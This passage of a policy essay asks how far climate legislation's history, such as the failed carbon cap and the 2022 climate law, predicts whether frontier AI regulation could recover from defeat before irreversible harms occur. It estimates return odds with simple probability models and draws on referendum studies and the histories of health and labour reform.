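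The analogy does not work for harms that nobody can undo. If AI systems permanently escaped human control, or helped someone release a pathogen that killed a large part of the population, a law passed the next year would come too late for the victims and perhaps for everyone. Advanced AI might also change who has the power to pass laws. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Christoph expects reform to become far harder once a few firms control even more of frontier AI, and thinks governments have two to three years to act.

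The deadline therefore matters most to people whose main concern is loss of control, and they have been among the strongest supporters of binding rules on frontier AI. They also have to allow for the delay between a law's passage and its effects. Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, but companies do not have to comply until 2028, after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake human researchers. A federal law passed in 2027 could easily take as long, because agencies need time to write detailed rules and hire people to enforce them.

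### The odds of a return in time

Suppose a defeated cause has a 1 in 12 chance of returning each year. The average wait is then twelve years, the same as the wait for the 2022 law. The chance that the cause has not returned is 11/12 after one year, (11/12)² after two years, and (11/12)ⁿ after n years. The chance that it has returned after n years is therefore 1 − (11/12)ⁿ.

| Time allowed | Chance that the cause has returned |
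|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% |
| 3 years | 23% |
| 5 years | 35% |
| 10 years | 58% |
| 24 years | 88% |

If the count starts at the end of 2026, the cause would very likely return before 2050, the expert panel's median date for AGI, assuming AGI arrives this century. It would have a 46% chance of returning by the end of 2033, the Metaculus median. If the relevant date is the end of 2027, the cause would very probably return too late.

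The chance of passing a law varies a great deal from year to year. After January 2011, Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress only in 2021 and 2022, and they passed their climate law in 2022. In most of the other years such a law had almost no chance. For AI, a new Congress takes office in January 2027 and a new president in January 2029. Someone who expects Trump to veto any serious bill would put the chance of a law close to zero until 2029, whatever the long-run average, while someone who thinks he would sign one would put it well above 1 in 12 for 2027.

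The 1 in 12 figure also depends on a single wait, which is very little evidence. A standard model is the exponential distribution, the continuous version of a constant yearly chance. If the average wait is *m* years, the probability of waiting longer than *t* years is e^(−t/m). A wait of 12 years or more would have only a 2.5% chance if the average were 3.25 years, as would a wait of 12 years or less if the average were 474 years. The 95% confidence interval for the average wait therefore runs from about 3 years to 474. The chance of a lost cause returning within five years is 79% at the low end of that range and 1% at the high end.

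Even this assumes that the case was picked at random, which is doubtful. People are more likely to study the failure of cap-and-trade as an analogy because climate legislation later came back. They write less about how to recover from a defeat when the cause disappeared afterward.

### Other causes that lost

In *How long do policy changes matter?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff built a much larger sample. He traced more than 800 state policies that American voters had approved or rejected in referendums since 1900, all by votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. Chance can decide votes that close, so the policies that passed and those that failed should be similar in most other ways. If the ones that passed are in force more often decades later, the vote itself is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

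After a hundred years, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, but few did after that. If the chance of passing had stayed constant at 1 in 12, practically all of them would have passed within a century. The chance therefore seems highest soon after a defeat, which is encouraging for people who lost recently but discouraging for those who have waited a long time.

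Freitas-Groff attributes this to fading interest. A question usually reaches the ballot when people care about it unusually strongly, and they think about it less afterwards, whichever side won. He found no evidence that policies create their own support over time. This fits the 2022 climate law, whose beneficiaries did little to save it.

Some of his secondary results suggest that defeats on AI may be less lasting. Votes had shorter-lived effects on subjects likely to attract more interest later, as AI very probably will. In his simulations, the effect of winning or losing was about 25% smaller after a century for policies with more than 55% support, because popular policies tend to pass eventually. In a much smaller sample from Congress, he found that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. California's SB 53 is a state-level example.

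His main result applies less well to the carbon cap, which did not come close to passing the Senate. He also counted a policy as having returned only if the later policy was a version of the original or an obvious substitute. The 2022 tax credits would probably not have qualified, so his figure of just under 40% is a better measure of how often a defeated policy is only delayed than of how often its aim returns in another form.

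Local votes offer more hopeful evidence. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found that when voters rejected a measure to preserve land, the defeat often did not last. But a town can usually vote on another land purchase soon after rejecting one, whereas a federal AI law needs a particular combination of senators and president.

National reforms that failed in Congress are closer to the AI case. President Clinton's health plan collapsed in September 1994, and President Obama signed his health law fifteen and a half years later, in March 2010. In 1997, while Republicans controlled Congress, reformers won a program to insure children in families with modest incomes. If they had insisted on the full plan, millions of children would have gone uninsured for longer. An AI law that required only incident reports might also do some good.

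Labour law reform has had a worse outcome. In 1977 the House passed a bill that would have made it easier for workers to form unions. President Carter supported it, but the following year its supporters could get only 58 of the 60 votes they needed to end a Senate filibuster. The House passed other bills with a similar purpose in 2007, 2020 and 2021, and none became law. Unions and their allies have kept trying, but they have gone 48 years without a law. A union law, like a rule on testing AI models, is regulation that fits badly into a reconciliation bill, so it generally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Health reform had that many Democratic votes when it needed them.

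Together, the climate, health and labour cases contain two returns in about 76 years of waiting. The same exponential model then gives an average wait of 38 years and a 12% chance of a return within five years. Like the climate case alone, these three cases are not a random sample, so the 38-year estimate is little more reliable than the 12-year one. But adding one unsuccessful cause cut the five-year chance by about two thirds, which is a good reason to distrust any estimate that counts only the causes that came back.

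### Few developers, many emitters

Climate change has billions of emitters. *Notes from the other existential risk* counts only a handful of frontier AI labs and a dozen or two states that matter, and suggests that this might make AI the more tractable problem, at least for now. Officials can inspect ten companies more easily than ten million, and a short law can cover most of the frontier. This makes a late return more useful, because a government that decided to regulate could put rules into effect quickly.

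Christoph draws on this concentration to propose a system close to cap-and-trade for AI. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total computing power available for them in each period, and issue tradable permits. Independent evaluations would raise or lower the number of permits each developer needs. For a run that used 100 units of computing power, a developer with strong safeguards might need 80 permits and a careless one 150. Safety work would therefore save developers money directly. Regulators could check most of the figures because data centres already record and bill for computing time.

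The weak point of a cap-and-trade system for AI is its unit, computing power. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so trading allowances between firms doesn't hurt the climate, but the same amount of computing power can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and relies on the risk multiplier to correct for it, which makes the system only as good as the evaluations. Developers also learn to get more out of the same computing power, so a constant cap would permit increasingly capable models. With so few buyers, a rich company might also buy permits mainly to keep them from its rivals.

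*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the opposite view of the number of actors, listing "more diverse actors" among the reasons AI is harder to govern than climate. This is hard to accept at the frontier, but it becomes more plausible a few months later, when other developers have caught up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones. The advantage of having few developers may therefore be temporary for any particular level of ability, and a late law could have to cover far more of them.

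### Benefits and rivals

*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that restraint is much harder to defend for AI than it was for climate, because people expect AI to bring benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody claimed for fossil fuels. Those expectations do make it harder for AI regulation to recover from a setback, but the essay probably underrates the benefits of fossil fuels. In 2009 they heated most homes and powered nearly every car, so voters could imagine losing something they already had. Most of AI's largest expected benefits have not arrived yet, and a rule that delayed a new model by three months would take nothing away from people who use the current one.

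The companies and their investors would lose more. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Two of its lessons are that efforts to reduce such risks often depend on support from the people who stand to lose from those efforts, and that the extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to produce action. It also suggests that AI companies might play down the danger, as fossil fuel companies did. The article in Resources is more favorable to the companies and says they have asked for federal involvement for years. Some have, but several of the same companies opposed SB 1047, so a general request for rules is poor evidence that a company will accept a particular one.

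Rivalry with China is a bigger obstacle to AI governance than it was to climate policy. Cutting emissions alone costs a country money and gives its competitors some advantage in trade, but a country that slows AI development alone may also fear for its military position. GCRI uses the race to build the first nuclear weapons to illustrate a possible AI race, and the nuclear race is a better comparison than global warming for this part of the problem.

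*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against treating China as a permanent adversary. Climate campaigners long thought China was obstructing progress, yet it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The essay says there are some early signs that China takes AI safety seriously, and suggests that talk of an arms race suits American labs that would rather avoid strict rules. The warning is sensible, but China expanded solar power largely because the industry was profitable and reduced its dependence on imported fuel, and it is still the largest emitter by far. Its climate record shows that it will act when doing so serves its interests. In AI, the interest it most likely shares with the United States is that neither government wants a system it cannot control.

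### Evidence, speed and substitutes

Climate scientists spent decades building a consensus, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the IPCC as a model for giving policy regular scientific support. The chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* stresses how little anyone knows about where human changes to the world will lead. The uncertainty is greater for AI, since physicists can estimate the warming from another billion tons of carbon dioxide but nobody can estimate the danger from another doubling of computing power. GCRI notes that people's incentives and outlook may especially influence how they view a risk when its size is uncertain, so weak consensus helps anyone with a reason to doubt the danger.

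Disagreement among experts about AI risk makes AI rules harder to establish, but perhaps not much harder to get through Congress. The IPCC had called warming unequivocal two years before Waxman-Markey, and the bill still fell far short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Expert disagreement is probably a bigger obstacle later, when officials have to decide what a law should require.

Faster technology reduces the odds of passing a law before an irreversible disaster only if politics doesn't speed up as well. Suppose the law has a constant 1 in 12 chance of arriving each year, and the disaster a 1 in 6 chance. The law comes first about a third of the time. If both chances doubled, it would still come first about a third of the time, only sooner. Interest in AI has recovered faster than interest in climate did, and California took only a year to pass its second bill. But federal elections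 still come every two years, and agencies and courts seldom move faster because a technology does.

A clearer disadvantage for AI governance is that it has no equivalent of cheap solar power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares climate policy with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It attributes the treaty's success to scientific consensus, the availability of alternative technologies, and financial help that made joining attractive to poorer countries. Substitutes were available almost from the start for ozone policy but came later for climate policy. By 2022 they had made avoiding a ton of emissions much cheaper than in 2010, which partly made up for the lost years.

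Delay brings no such benefit for AI unless safety methods improve faster than the models they are meant for. Better testing and monitoring could make up for delay in this way. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling as chips and software improve, so more developers can afford to build models that only the leading companies could have built a few years earlier. A law passed in 2029 might have better safety tools to draw on than one passed in 2027, but it would also have to cover more companies, including some that legislators don't yet know about.
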